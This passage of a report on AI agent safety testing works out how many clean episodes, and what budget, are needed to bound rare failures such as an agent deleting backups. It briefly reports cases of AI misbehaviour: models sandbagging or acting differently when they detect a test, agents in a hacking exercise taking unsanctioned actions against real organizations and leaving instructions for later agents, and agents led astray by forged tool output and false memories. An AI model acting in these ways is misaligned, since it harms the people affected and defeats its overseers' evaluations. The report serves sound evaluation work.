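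A Bayesian analysis can also give a best estimate of the failure rate. Winkler and colleagues warn against treating an upper bound as that estimate. With a uniform prior, the average failure rate after 2,995 episodes without a failure is about 1 in 3,000, a third of the upper bound. A company that wants to forecast its expected losses should use the average.

### Lessons from safety-critical software

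Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago, with much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would average about 10 billion hours between failures, or more than a million years. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

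They also reject the common shortcut of multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and a wrong result gets through only if two versions fail together. If the failures were independent, this would happen about 3 times in 100 million hours. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the true rate could be 1 in 100,000 hours, and a year of testing would probably not reveal any joint failures. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

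For agents, too, multiplying failure rates assumes that the failures are independent. If the server agent tries to delete a backup once in 1,000 episodes, and a permission check misses one forbidden command in 1,000, multiplying gives one lost backup in a million episodes. The true rate could be higher, because an unusual file path might both confuse the agent and get past the check. To support the one-in-a-million figure, the tester needs evidence about how often the two fail together.

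Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer has no useful prior knowledge, a system that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. So after 2,995 clean server episodes, there is an even chance that the next 2,995 will also be clean. They also cite British nuclear guidelines that barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

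Agents are easier to test in one respect than flight software, which has to process ten or more inputs every second and so needs an extremely low failure rate per input. Butler and Finelli accept that testing could establish very low failure rates for a system that receives inputs rarely and can process them quickly in a test. The server agent can't run much faster than in real use, but a tester can run many copies at once. With 1,000 sandboxes, the 3 million episodes needed to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in a million would take about four months.

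In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then are whether the test environment and the software that checks the results can be trusted. They also correct readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing somebody can afford.

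### What the counts assume

These counts are valid only if the episodes are independent, the tasks resemble those in deployment, the agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use, and grading finds every failure. If repeats of one task tend to fail together, the episodes are not independent and more of them are needed.

Differences between test and deployment can be worse, because running more episodes doesn't correct them. Suppose 2% of real servers keep their backups on a linked disk, and the agent deletes the backups in one out of ten such cases. Its failure rate in deployment is then at least 1 in 500. If no test server has a linked disk, even a million episodes will not reveal the problem. More generally, Kaur states that without some assumption linking the test tasks to the real ones, a test with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

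Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to handle such gaps by counting the system as failing whenever an assumption is violated. Under that rule, if 1% of real tasks are unlike anything in the test, the tester can't claim a failure rate below 1%, no matter how many episodes finish without a failure.

Tests can differ greatly from real use. Kaur compared two widely used suites of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the suites might still resemble real attacks.

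Kaur cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they recognize. That research is about models hiding their abilities, whereas a test for deleted backups would be misleading if the agent were more careful than usual. The research is therefore some evidence that models can behave differently when they detect a test, but it doesn't show how much this would lower a measured failure rate.

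If the server agent recognizes 90% of the test episodes as tests and never deletes a backup in those, only about 300 of the 2,995 episodes show how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its failure rate in deployment is then about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If it recognizes every test, no number of episodes without a failure can bound that rate.

Kaur recommends checking that a test can provoke the failure at all by running it on a model known to have the problem. A tester could give the server test to an agent known to delete backups and count how often it does so. But even if that agent fails as often as expected, the agent being tested may be better at recognizing tests, and its episodes without failures would then be weaker evidence than they appear.

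## What would those episode counts cost at present prices?

One episode of the server test costs about $6.08 at August and September 2026 prices. Tokens cost $4.94 with caching, the container $0.11, and one reading by a judge model $0.63. Human review adds about $0.40 if the judge wrongly flags 1% of episodes and an engineer spends 20 minutes on each flag. Showing that the agent deletes backups in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes takes 2,995 clean episodes, which would cost about $18,000.

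### The price of a bound

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean episodes | At $2 each | At $6 each | At $10 each | At $80 each | Machine-hours | Reviewer-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $600 | $1,800 | $3,000 | $24,000 | 299 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $6,000 | $18,000 | $30,000 | $240,000 | 2,995 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $60,000 | $180,000 | $300,000 | $2.4 million | 29,956 | 100 |
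| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $600,000 | $1.8 million | $3 million | $24 million | 299,572 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | $6 million | $18 million | $30 million | $240 million | 3 million | 10,000 |

The hours assume one-hour episodes and a 1% false-alarm rate, though an $80 episode would probably run much longer than an hour. The dollar figures already include the cost of these hours.

The other prices correspond to real tests. Kapoor and colleagues paid a little under $2 per episode. Ten dollars is about the average for AISI's hacking exercises capped at 50 million tokens, and close to the $9.76 per run that *Timeline-Bench* (2026), a test of video-editing agents, estimates for GPT-6 Astra. An attempt at AISI's simulated corporate network, capped at 100 million tokens, would cost $58 to $120 by the estimates above, so $80 is a reasonable middle figure.

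These are minimum costs. A plan that allows one failure needs 58% more episodes, and grading that catches only 80% of failures raises that number by another 25%. With both, supporting the 1-in-1,000 claim costs about $36,000 instead of $18,000.

### What a budget buys

A tester with a fixed budget can work backwards. If B is the money available for running episodes and c is the cost of each, the tester can afford B/c episodes. By the rule of three, if all of them are clean,

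upper bound ≈ 3c ÷ B

| Budget | At $2 each | At $6 each | At $10 each | At $80 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 560 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 42 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 420 |
| $1 million | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 56,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 4,200 |
| $10 million | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 560,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 42,000 |

So $100,000 buys enough episodes to bound the failure rate at about 1.8 in 10,000 for the server agent, but only at about 1 in 400 for an agent whose episodes cost $80 each.

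The tester has to subtract fixed costs from the budget before using the formula. A week of setup and 100 newly written server tasks would cost $52,800 at an engineer's rate of $120 an hour. That leaves $47,200 of a $100,000 budget, enough for about 7,900 episodes and a bound of 1 in 2,600. With a budget of $1 million, the same fixed costs weaken the bound by only about 5%.

### Published bills

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete account of costs in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos*. In their benchmark, Video2World, an agent watches a video of a robot or person handling objects, then writes a program that recreates the scene in a simulator. Nine agents each attempted all 222 tasks once, for 1,998 episodes in total.

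| | Total | Per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Model charges | $9,746 | $4.88 |
| Agent running time | 1,044 hours | 31 minutes |
| GPU time for grading | 286 hours | 8.6 minutes |

The team calculated the totals from average costs per episode, and for two agents it used token counts and list prices instead of invoices. Grading ran on the Nvidia L40S, a mid-range GPU. At the Modal prices given earlier for an A10 and an H100, the GPU time for grading would cost between $280 and $1,230, adding at most about an eighth to the bill. These figures exclude labor, although people refined the reference solutions by hand.

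The average of $4.88 happens to be close to the token cost of a server episode, but costs differed widely between agents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.23 per episode and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $14.03. At those rates, the model charges for supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 would be about $700 for DeepSeek and $42,000 for Fable. Costs also varied between episodes run by the same agent. GPT-6 Astra's median episode cost $3.91 but its average was $6.40, so a tester who budgeted from the median would run out of money about three fifths of the way through.

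The server estimate depends heavily on a working cache. *VibeVideoBench* (2026), in which agents make videos by writing code, reports an average of $15.38 per task for Claude Opus 5.5, the model in the server example. Cache writes made up 76% of that, or about $11.70. Even at twice the normal input price, that would pay for about 1.5 million tokens, while the server agent writes only 158,500. The video agents may read much more new material, or slow rendering may let their caches expire. If the server agent's cache failed on a third of its calls, an episode would cost about $16, and supporting the 1-in-1,000 claim would cost $48,000.

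Costs also differed widely in *SpecBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents cheat on long programming tasks. A run cost about $3 on average with Claude Code and $51 with Codex. The two agents ran different models.

Short episodes are much cheaper. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) gives agents 555 tasks in simulated business software. One pass costs an estimated $4.77 with GPT-5.6 Luna to $191 with Claude Opus 5, or from under a cent to 34 cents per episode, not counting the simulator and the judge. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 with Luna would cost about $2,600 in model charges. But if human review of false alarms still cost 40 cents per episode, it would add $120,000.

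### How large real tests are

Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 episodes across nine models and nine benchmarks, an average of 268 for each pairing of model and benchmark. If all 268 finished without a failure, the upper bound on that model's failure rate on that benchmark would be 1.1%. One of the coding benchmarks has only 50 tasks, so a single pass through it without a failure gives a bound of 5.8%.

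Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Each combination would then have about 2,150 episodes, enough to bound the failure rate at roughly 1 in 700 if repeats of a task were independent. The leaderboard has paused evaluations of new models to concentrate on reliability.

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) test for harm directly in *Risky-Bench*. They gave seven agents everyday jobs, such as ordering food and booking travel, and attacked them with forged tool output, false memories and similar tricks. Each agent ran about 1,000 episodes, and all seven together cost an estimated $1,500, or 21 cents per episode. That estimate may be too low, because the team's token counts and prices imply about twice the stated cost for the two most expensive models. The attacks succeeded in 25% to 60% of cases, depending on the agent. For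 failures that common, 1,000 episodes are plenty, since the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points.

Labeling about 1,750 of the records took 45 hours of human work, or a minute and a half per record. At $120 an hour, that would cost $5,400, more than three times the estimated cost of running all seven agents.

When episodes are long, testers have to accept far smaller samples. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model attacked the simulated corporate network ten times and succeeded three times. That is enough to show that the model can complete the attack. But if a tester looked for a harmful side effect and found none in ten attempts, the upper bound on its rate would be 26%.

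The table compares these tests with *CFAgentBench* (2026), which runs 40 construction-finance tasks five times each. The last column uses each test's own cost per episode, which in most cases excludes grading.

| Test | Episodes per agent | Upper bound if all are clean | Cost per episode | Cost of a 1-in-1,000 claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, simulated network | 10 | 26% | about $80 | $240,000 |
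| *CFAgentBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 1.5% | $0.29 | $850 |
| Tang and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 | 222 | 1.3% | $14.03 | $42,000 |
| Kapoor and colleagues, average | 268 | 1.1% | $1.84 | $5,500 |
| *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Claude Opus 5 | 555 | 0.5% | $0.34 | $1,000 |
| Zheng and colleagues, average | about 1,000 | 0.3% | $0.21 | $640 |

Running many more episodes doesn't necessarily give a better bound on the failure rate. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports 489,380 simulated robot attempts, which cost over $120,000 in model charges and took over 28,000 GPU-hours. The attempts were cheap partly because each involved only one or two model calls on average. The study compared 4,025 combinations of task, models and surrounding software, with around 120 attempts each, so a combination with no failures gives a bound of about 2.5%. If a single agent had completed all the attempts without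 a failure, the bound would be about 1 in 160,000.

Small tests find common failures. In the hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times, 10 runs contained unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of 21% (95% confidence interval roughly 11% to 35%), and the tenth was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. Five other models had none in a combined 44 runs. With about nine runs per model, seeing no failures is compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, so the exercise can't show that those five models are safer than Mythos 5.

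The interval for Mythos 5 is probably too narrow, because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. A test of 122 independent runs would have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 2.4% of runs, but only an 11% chance of catching one that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

Developers report failure rates far below any these tests could establish. Vaughan gives a rate of 0.019%, or about 1 in 5,300, for GPT-5.6 Sol's destructive behavior in simulated internal use. Estimating such a rate from full server episodes, with a standard error of 25% of the rate, would take about 84,000 episodes and cost about $505,000. OpenAI's observations were presumably much cheaper, since each covered only one turn of a session.

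### Will falling prices solve the problem?

If the cost per episode halves, the same budget gives a bound twice as strong. Whether that cost is falling depends on what is held constant when comparing prices over time.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025, multiplying the tokens each model used by the prices at the time. Among the best-value models, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. Developers can therefore expect to pay less next year to test a model of the same ability, but may pay more if they always test the newest one.

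*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks list prices from January 2025 to July 2026. For models of equal capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%), nearly all because better models were released at similar prices. The price of any one model, which determines the cost of testing it, fell by only about 7% a year. Discounts could make actual prices fall faster.

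Moving from a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million on the same budget requires episodes that cost a thousandth as much. If prices fell tenfold each year, this would take three years. If they fell 40% a year, it would take nearly 14 years, and at 7% a year it would take about a century.

The price of an episode also depends on how many tokens it uses, and a newer model may use more on the same task. Zhu finds that the data don't establish a decline in the price per completed task when quality is held constant. The token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026, and all the intervals are wide enough to include both a rise and a fall. Emberson and Roodman, whose work Zhu cites, estimate that the cost of completing tasks has dropped about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's series can't test that estimate because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's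 cost frontier.

If tokens became ten times cheaper, the cost of the server episode would fall only by a factor of 5.7, to about $1.07, because the container and human review would still cost 51 cents in total.

People also run agents more often when tokens are cheaper, and more runs require a lower failure rate to keep the yearly risk the same. The company that runs the server agent 200 times a day needs 4.3 million episodes without a failure to show that its yearly risk of losing backups is below 5%. That test would cost about $26 million, roughly 70 times what the company pays for the agent's tokens in a year. Lower token prices would reduce both costs, so testing would still be far more expensive than use.

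### Paying again for each version

Each new version of the agent needs its own clean episodes. A developer who releases six versions a year would therefore pay about $108,000 a year to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each version, or about $1.1 million for 1 in 10,000. The total would be lower if there were good reason to count some of the evidence from earlier versions.

Measuring a new model's success costs much less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight benchmarks at about $800, and *CFAgentBench* costs $35 to $57 for each new frontier model. Testers can afford to update these results with every release, but supporting the server claim costs over twenty times as much as running all eight benchmarks.

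A tester may not know when the model version has changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice and kept the same name. They also warn that services that resell access to many models can supply differently compressed copies under one name. A set of 2,995 episodes spread over several days could mix two versions, leaving too few clean episodes of either to support the claim.

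### Who can afford which bound

With $1,000, a student could run about 170 server episodes and show that the failure rate is below 1.8%. A research group that spent as much as Video2World did could show that it is below about 1 in 560, and $40,000, the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, would lower that bound to about 1 in 2,200. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 for the server agent would cost $180,000, which is more than any of these budgets.

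For the largest developers, $180,000 is a small sum. Hugging Face uses a figure of $50 million to $100 million for the cost of training a frontier model, and $180,000 is at most 0.4% of that. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in a million would cost $18 million, or 18% to 36% of the training cost. If each episode cost $80, as in a long cyber exercise, supporting the same claim would cost $240 million, which is more than the training itself.

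Independent testers therefore can't easily check the lowest failure rates that a developer claims. Hugging Face points out that developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay separately for overlapping tests, then publish a score without the underlying records. The EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on AI evaluation, has created a shared format for such records. Pooling those records could especially help with rare failures. If four groups each ran 2,995 server episodes without a failure, each could claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, while their combined results would support a limit of about 1 in 4,000 at no extra cost. The pooled claim would be valid only if all four tested the same version under the same failure rule, and agreed to share their results before knowing whether any of them had found a failure.

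## How should a fixed budget be divided among tasks, repeats and episode length?

The prices above are based on treating every episode as an independent draw from the agent's real work. In practice, a tester writes a limited number of tasks and runs each one several times, because writing a new server task takes an engineer about four hours and costs roughly $500, while running an existing task again costs $6. A fixed budget can cover many tasks run once each or a few tasks run hundreds of times. The tester must also choose which kinds of task to favor and how long to let each episode run.

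### Tasks against repeats

Suppose the tester draws K tasks at random from the agent's real work, runs each one m times, and uses the share of episodes with a failure as the estimated failure rate. The variance of that estimate is

variance = σ_b²/K + σ_w²/(K·m)

The between-task variance, σ_b², measures how much the probability of failure differs from one task to another. The within-task variance, σ_w², measures how much the outcome varies between runs of the same task. More repeats per task reduce only the within-task contribution to the variance of the estimated failure rate, while more tasks reduce both contributions.

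If new tasks cost nothing, the tester should run each task once and keep adding tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 400 runs, in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance within tasks. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks forty times each. By the same formula, running 400 tasks once each would lower the standard error by a further 47%.

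When tasks cost money, a few repeats are worth buying. The whole test costs K·(c_task + m·c_run), where c_task is the cost of writing a task and c_run the cost of an episode. For a fixed budget, the best m minimizes the variance multiplied by the cost:

(σ_b² + σ_w²/m)·(c_task + m·c_run)

Multiplied out, this contains a term that rises with m, m·c_run·σ_b², and a term that falls, c_task·σ_w²/m. The product is smallest when they are equal, which gives

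m* = √(c_task·σ_w² ÷ (c_run·σ_b²))

With $500 per task, $6 per episode and equal variances, m* is about 9. A budget of $100,000 could then be divided as follows:

| Episodes per task | Tasks | Total episodes | Variance compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 | 197 | 64% higher |
| 5 | 188 | 940 | 3% higher |
| 9 | 180 | 1,620 | best |
| 20 | 161 | 3,220 | 6% higher |
| 100 | 90 | 9,000 | 82% higher |

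Anything from 5 to 20 repeats works nearly as well as 9, so the tester needs only a rough idea of the variances. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the same formula and also find that numbers of repeats near the best value work nearly as well. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found that the variance within tasks was only 0.28 times the variance between tasks. With that ratio, about 5 episodes per task would be best for the server test.

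### The design effect

Repeats of one task tend to have the same outcome, so they carry less information than the same number of independent episodes. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ = σ_b² ÷ (σ_b² + σ_w²), measures this tendency. A tester who treats all the episodes as independent understates the variance by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

With equal variances, ρ is 0.5, and nine episodes per task give a design effect of 5. The 1,620 episodes in the table therefore provide about as much information as 324 independent ones.

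Zhou and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.744 between repeated runs on the same problem. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five times. The design effect of five runs was about 4, so confidence intervals that ignored it were half as wide as they should have been. For the median model, unlimited repeats would have made the correct interval only 14% narrower than a single run would. Mustahsan and colleagues measured correlations from 0.304 to 0.774 for agents answering GAIA questions, which require tools such as web search. The lowest value was for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, of which it answered 6.6% correctly.

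These correlations describe success on ordinary tasks, and the correlation for a rare failure could be very different. Suppose the server agent can delete backups only on certain vulnerable tasks, and does so on those with probability q. If vulnerable tasks are rare, ρ is approximately q. An overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could come from 1 task in 500 on which the agent fails half the time, which makes ρ about 0.5. It could also come from 1 task in 50 on which the agent fails once in 20 episodes, which makes ρ about 0.05 and raises the best number of repeats from 9 to about 40. A tester who has seen no failures can't calculate ρ from the results, and so has to choose m by guessing how the failure happens.

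### Why a thousand repeats of one task are not enough

If the server agent completes one task 1,000 times without a failure, its failure rate on that task is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But suppose it always deletes the backups on 1 task in 100 and never on the others. A tester who picks one task at random then has a 99% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 repeats, even though the failure rate over all tasks is 1%.

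This all-or-nothing pattern is the worst case for repeats. If the agent always fails on a share p of tasks and never on the rest, the chance that K random tasks all show no failures is (1 − p)ᴷ, however often the tester repeats each one. Without an assumption about ρ, the upper bound on the overall failure rate therefore depends on the number of tasks, not the number of episodes. If the tester uses a single task and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound is 95%. To support a claim that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995 different tasks with no failures, which would cost about $1.5 million to write and run once each.

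The rule of three still works if the claim covers only the tasks in the test. If 100 server tasks each run 30 times without a failure, the rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the average failure rate over those 100 tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the usual interval, which pools all the runs, was about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about the problems tested.

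The number of tasks needed to compare agents depends on the benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed comparisons between agents on only part of each benchmark. For AppWorld, 15% of the tasks were enough to reproduce most decisions from the full benchmark, while SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. For SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software repairs, even 95% left too many comparisons undecided.

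### Repeating only some tasks

A tester can repeat some tasks more often than others. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, propose running every task once and then repeating a random subset. Running every task removes the error from sampling tasks. The repeats show how often two runs of the same task disagree, which limits how far the unobserved runs could move the score. With only one run per task, the tester couldn't measure that disagreement, so a valid confidence interval would have to stay wide even if the estimate were exactly right.

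They tested the design on recorded answers to 880 programming tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, with five answers per task from each of 16 model configurations. They drew 1,100 of each configuration's 4,400 answers, taking one for every task and a second for 220 random tasks. For comparison, they drew 1,100 answers at random from the whole set. Their design gave a narrower 95% interval on average in 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%. Repeating only 88 tasks reduced the width by 19%, and repeating all 880 reduced it by 32%, so most of the benefit came from the first 220 repeats. So few repeats are enough because LiveCodeBench's tasks already exist. The formula for m* gives more repeats for the server test because each new task costs $500.

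These results come from recorded coding answers in which successes were common, so the method may not suit rare agent failures. On recorded agent runs of up to two episodes each, its main interval was narrower than the one from random sampling in only 6 of 144 comparisons. It may also do worse when there are no failures. With 880 tasks, 220 repeats and no failures, the simpler of the paper's formulas gives an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate, while the rule of three gives 0.27% for 1,100 independent episodes. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading their efficiency estimates as safety guarantees. Testers can still adopt the paper's precaution of choosing the repeated tasks at random before seeing any outcomes.

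### Groups with different risks

Some tasks are more likely than others to cause the failure. The server agent, for example, is more likely to delete backups stored beside old log files than backups on a separate disk. In *stratified sampling*, the tester divides the tasks into groups, measures the failure rate in each, and weights each rate by the group's share of real use.

Let W_h be the share of group h, n_h its number of episodes, c_h the cost of each, and σ_h the standard deviation of its outcomes, which is √(p_h(1 − p_h)) for a failure rate of p_h. The variance of the overall estimate is the sum of W_h²σ_h²/n_h over the groups. One more episode in group h reduces the variance by about W_h²σ_h²/n_h² and costs c_h. If a dollar reduced the variance more in one group than in another, the tester could improve the estimate by moving money between them. At the best split, the reduction per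 dollar is therefore equal in all groups, which gives

n_h ∝ W_h·σ_h ÷ √c_h

*TS-Neyman* (2026) traces the version with equal costs to Jerzy Neyman in 1934. *Index-Assisted Stratified Sampling for Online Aggregation* (2026) uses the version with unequal costs to speed up database queries.

Suppose that 5% of server tasks are risky, with a failure rate of 1 in 100, and that the rest have a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The overall rate is about 5.1 in 10,000. With equal costs, the formula assigns 62% of the episodes to the risky group:

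| 10,000 episodes | In proportion to real use | Best split |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes on risky tasks | 500 | 6,235 |
| Episodes on other tasks | 9,500 | 3,765 |
| Expected failures | 5 | 62 |
| Standard error of the overall rate | 2.2 in 10,000 | 0.8 in 10,000 |

The variance falls about eightfold. The tester would need 79,000 episodes to get the same precision from a proportional split. If a risky episode cost four times as much as an ordinary one, the risky group's best share would fall to 45% of the episodes.

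The best split depends on failure rates the tester doesn't yet know. If the ordinary tasks fail once in 1,000 episodes, the split calculated to be best has a standard error of 4.9 in 10,000, compared with 3.8 for the proportional one. The estimate is less precise but still unbiased. A mistake about each group's share of real use is more serious. If risky tasks make up 10% of real use and the tester assumes 5%, the estimate will be about half the true rate, and running more episodes won't correct it.

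A pilot can help estimate the failure rates, but it can mislead if it records no failures. A group of tasks that fails in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of showing no failures in a 100-episode pilot. If the tester then sets σ_h to zero, the formula gives that group no further episodes, even if it contains the riskiest tasks. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by combining the results of all tasks in a Bayesian model, which keeps every estimated variance above zero, and by giving every task at least one new run after the pilot. In 107 pairings of a model and a benchmark, this method reduced the variance of the estimate by 12.8% to 33.6% on average, depending on the budget. Knowing each task's variance exactly would have reduced it by about 60%.

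Their benchmarks measured ordinary success. When failures are rare, a pilot of a few hundred episodes will probably produce none in any group that matters, so it can't show which group is riskier. The grouping then has to be based on past incidents, adversarial tests or an understanding of how the agent could cause the failure.

### Bounding a rate or searching for failures

The best split for estimating a rate can be a poor one for bounding it. If no failures occur in two groups, the results rule out only combinations of rates for which n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ is greater than about 3. The worst remaining possibility puts all the risk in the group that has the fewest episodes relative to its share of real use. The upper bound is therefore

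upper bound ≈ 3 × the largest value of W_h/n_h

When no episode fails, the upper bound on the failure rate in real use is lowest if each type of task gets episodes in proportion to its share of that use. With 10,000 episodes and no failures, a proportional split gives a bound of about 1 in 3,300. Putting 62% of the episodes on risky tasks raises the bound to 1 in 1,300, because ordinary tasks make up 95% of real use but get only 3,765 episodes.

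Concentrating on risky tasks reduces the number of episodes needed if other evidence rules out failures elsewhere. Suppose file permissions make it impossible for the agent to delete backups on the ordinary 95% of tasks. Then 2,995 clean episodes on randomly drawn risky tasks would bound the overall rate at 1 in 20,000. If the evidence about the permissions were wrong, that bound might not hold.

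A developer who wants to find failures to fix, rather than estimate a failure rate, should concentrate the episodes much more. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) replayed 824 recorded runs of an agent on 70 airline tasks from τ-bench. They scored the harm of a failure from 1 for a read-only request to 5 for an irreversible action. At each step, their method used the results so far and each task's features to draw a plausible failure probability for every task. It then multiplied each probability by the task's harm score and ran the task with the highest product. After 50 runs, it had found 3.5 times as much harm-weighted failure as dividing the runs equally among the tasks. The advantage shrank as the budget approached all 824 runs.

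These failures were common, and 46 of the 70 tasks had at least one, so the method had early failures to learn from. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it would probably have to rely on the harm scores and task features for the whole test. The share of its episodes that fail can't be used as a failure rate, because the method is designed to return to tasks that have failed.

### How long each episode should be

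Short episodes are cheaper per model call because the agent rereads less text. But every episode has some costs that don't depend on its length, so very short ones are wasteful too. If these fixed costs are F and rereading costs βT² for an episode of T calls, the episode costs F + βT². If every call has the same small chance of causing the failure, an episode's chance of failure is proportional to T. The tester therefore wants the largest value of

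T ÷ (F + βT²)

This occurs when F equals βT², so the cheapest length is

T* = √(F/β)

Costs proportional to T, such as output tokens and machine time, don't change the answer because they add the same amount to every call.

For the server agent, β is about $0.0003, and F is about 46 cents, mostly for human review of false alarms. The cheapest episode length is therefore about 39 calls, at 5.0 cents per call, compared with 6.1 cents in a 100-call episode. Showing that the agent fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 calls would cost about $14,900 with 39-call episodes and $18,200 with 100-call episodes. If each fresh start cost $3, perhaps because the tester had to restore a large database, the cheapest length would be 100 calls.

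Short episodes save money only if the risk is constant, and for many failures it won't be. The server agent might delete old logs and temporary files first, and delete the backups only when nothing else is left. If that never happens before the 80th call, no number of 39-call episodes will reveal it. Cheng and colleagues prove more generally that when the decisive event can come at the very end of a run, incomplete runs may provide no information about the outcome. The number of useful observations is then limited to the number of complete runs the budget can pay for.

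Success on long tasks also depends on later steps. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, the ten attempts were more likely than the long one to produce a solution only once the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens. With a smaller total, each short attempt ended too early. Unless the tester has good evidence that the risk is constant throughout an episode, test episodes should be as long as those in deployment.

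### Where to set the token cap

AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when it raised the token cap from 10 million to 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have concluded that the agents couldn't solve those tasks, and would have missed any harmful action they took later.

The token cap affects long tasks most. AISI reports that no model completed The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, one recent model had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. Raising the cap to 50 million tokens gave it the same success rate on tasks that take a person about four hours. In the server test, a cap of 5 million tokens would cut the token count by 41%, but it would stop the agent after about 75 of its 100 calls, so evaluators would not see the last quarter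 of its commands.

A higher cap makes little difference on some benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues raised the caps beyond those in typical published tests and measured the average gain in success:

| Benchmark | Typical cap, in tokens | Higher cap, in tokens | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
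| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

On SWE-Bench Pro, when models got no feedback on their answers, 92% of runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and 8% ran out of tokens. Running out of tokens doesn't prove that the token limit is too low. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit the limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, yet a much higher limit barely improved its success rate.

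To choose a cap, AISI describes a measure proposed by Irregular, *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Under a very low cap, few attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the cap rises, then increases again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that can't succeed. Suppose 100 pilot episodes of the server task gave these results:

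| Cap | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | 40 | $6.25 |
| Medium | $500 | 90 | $5.56 |
| High | $900 | 92 | $9.78 |

The medium cap is the most economical for measuring success. The tester can calculate all three rows from one set of episodes run under the high cap by checking what each episode had achieved when it reached the lower caps. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used this method on security agents. Larger budgets increased success on Cybench but brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a test of defensive work. The method assumes that agents would have acted the same way under a lower cap, which may be false if they can see how many tokens they have left.

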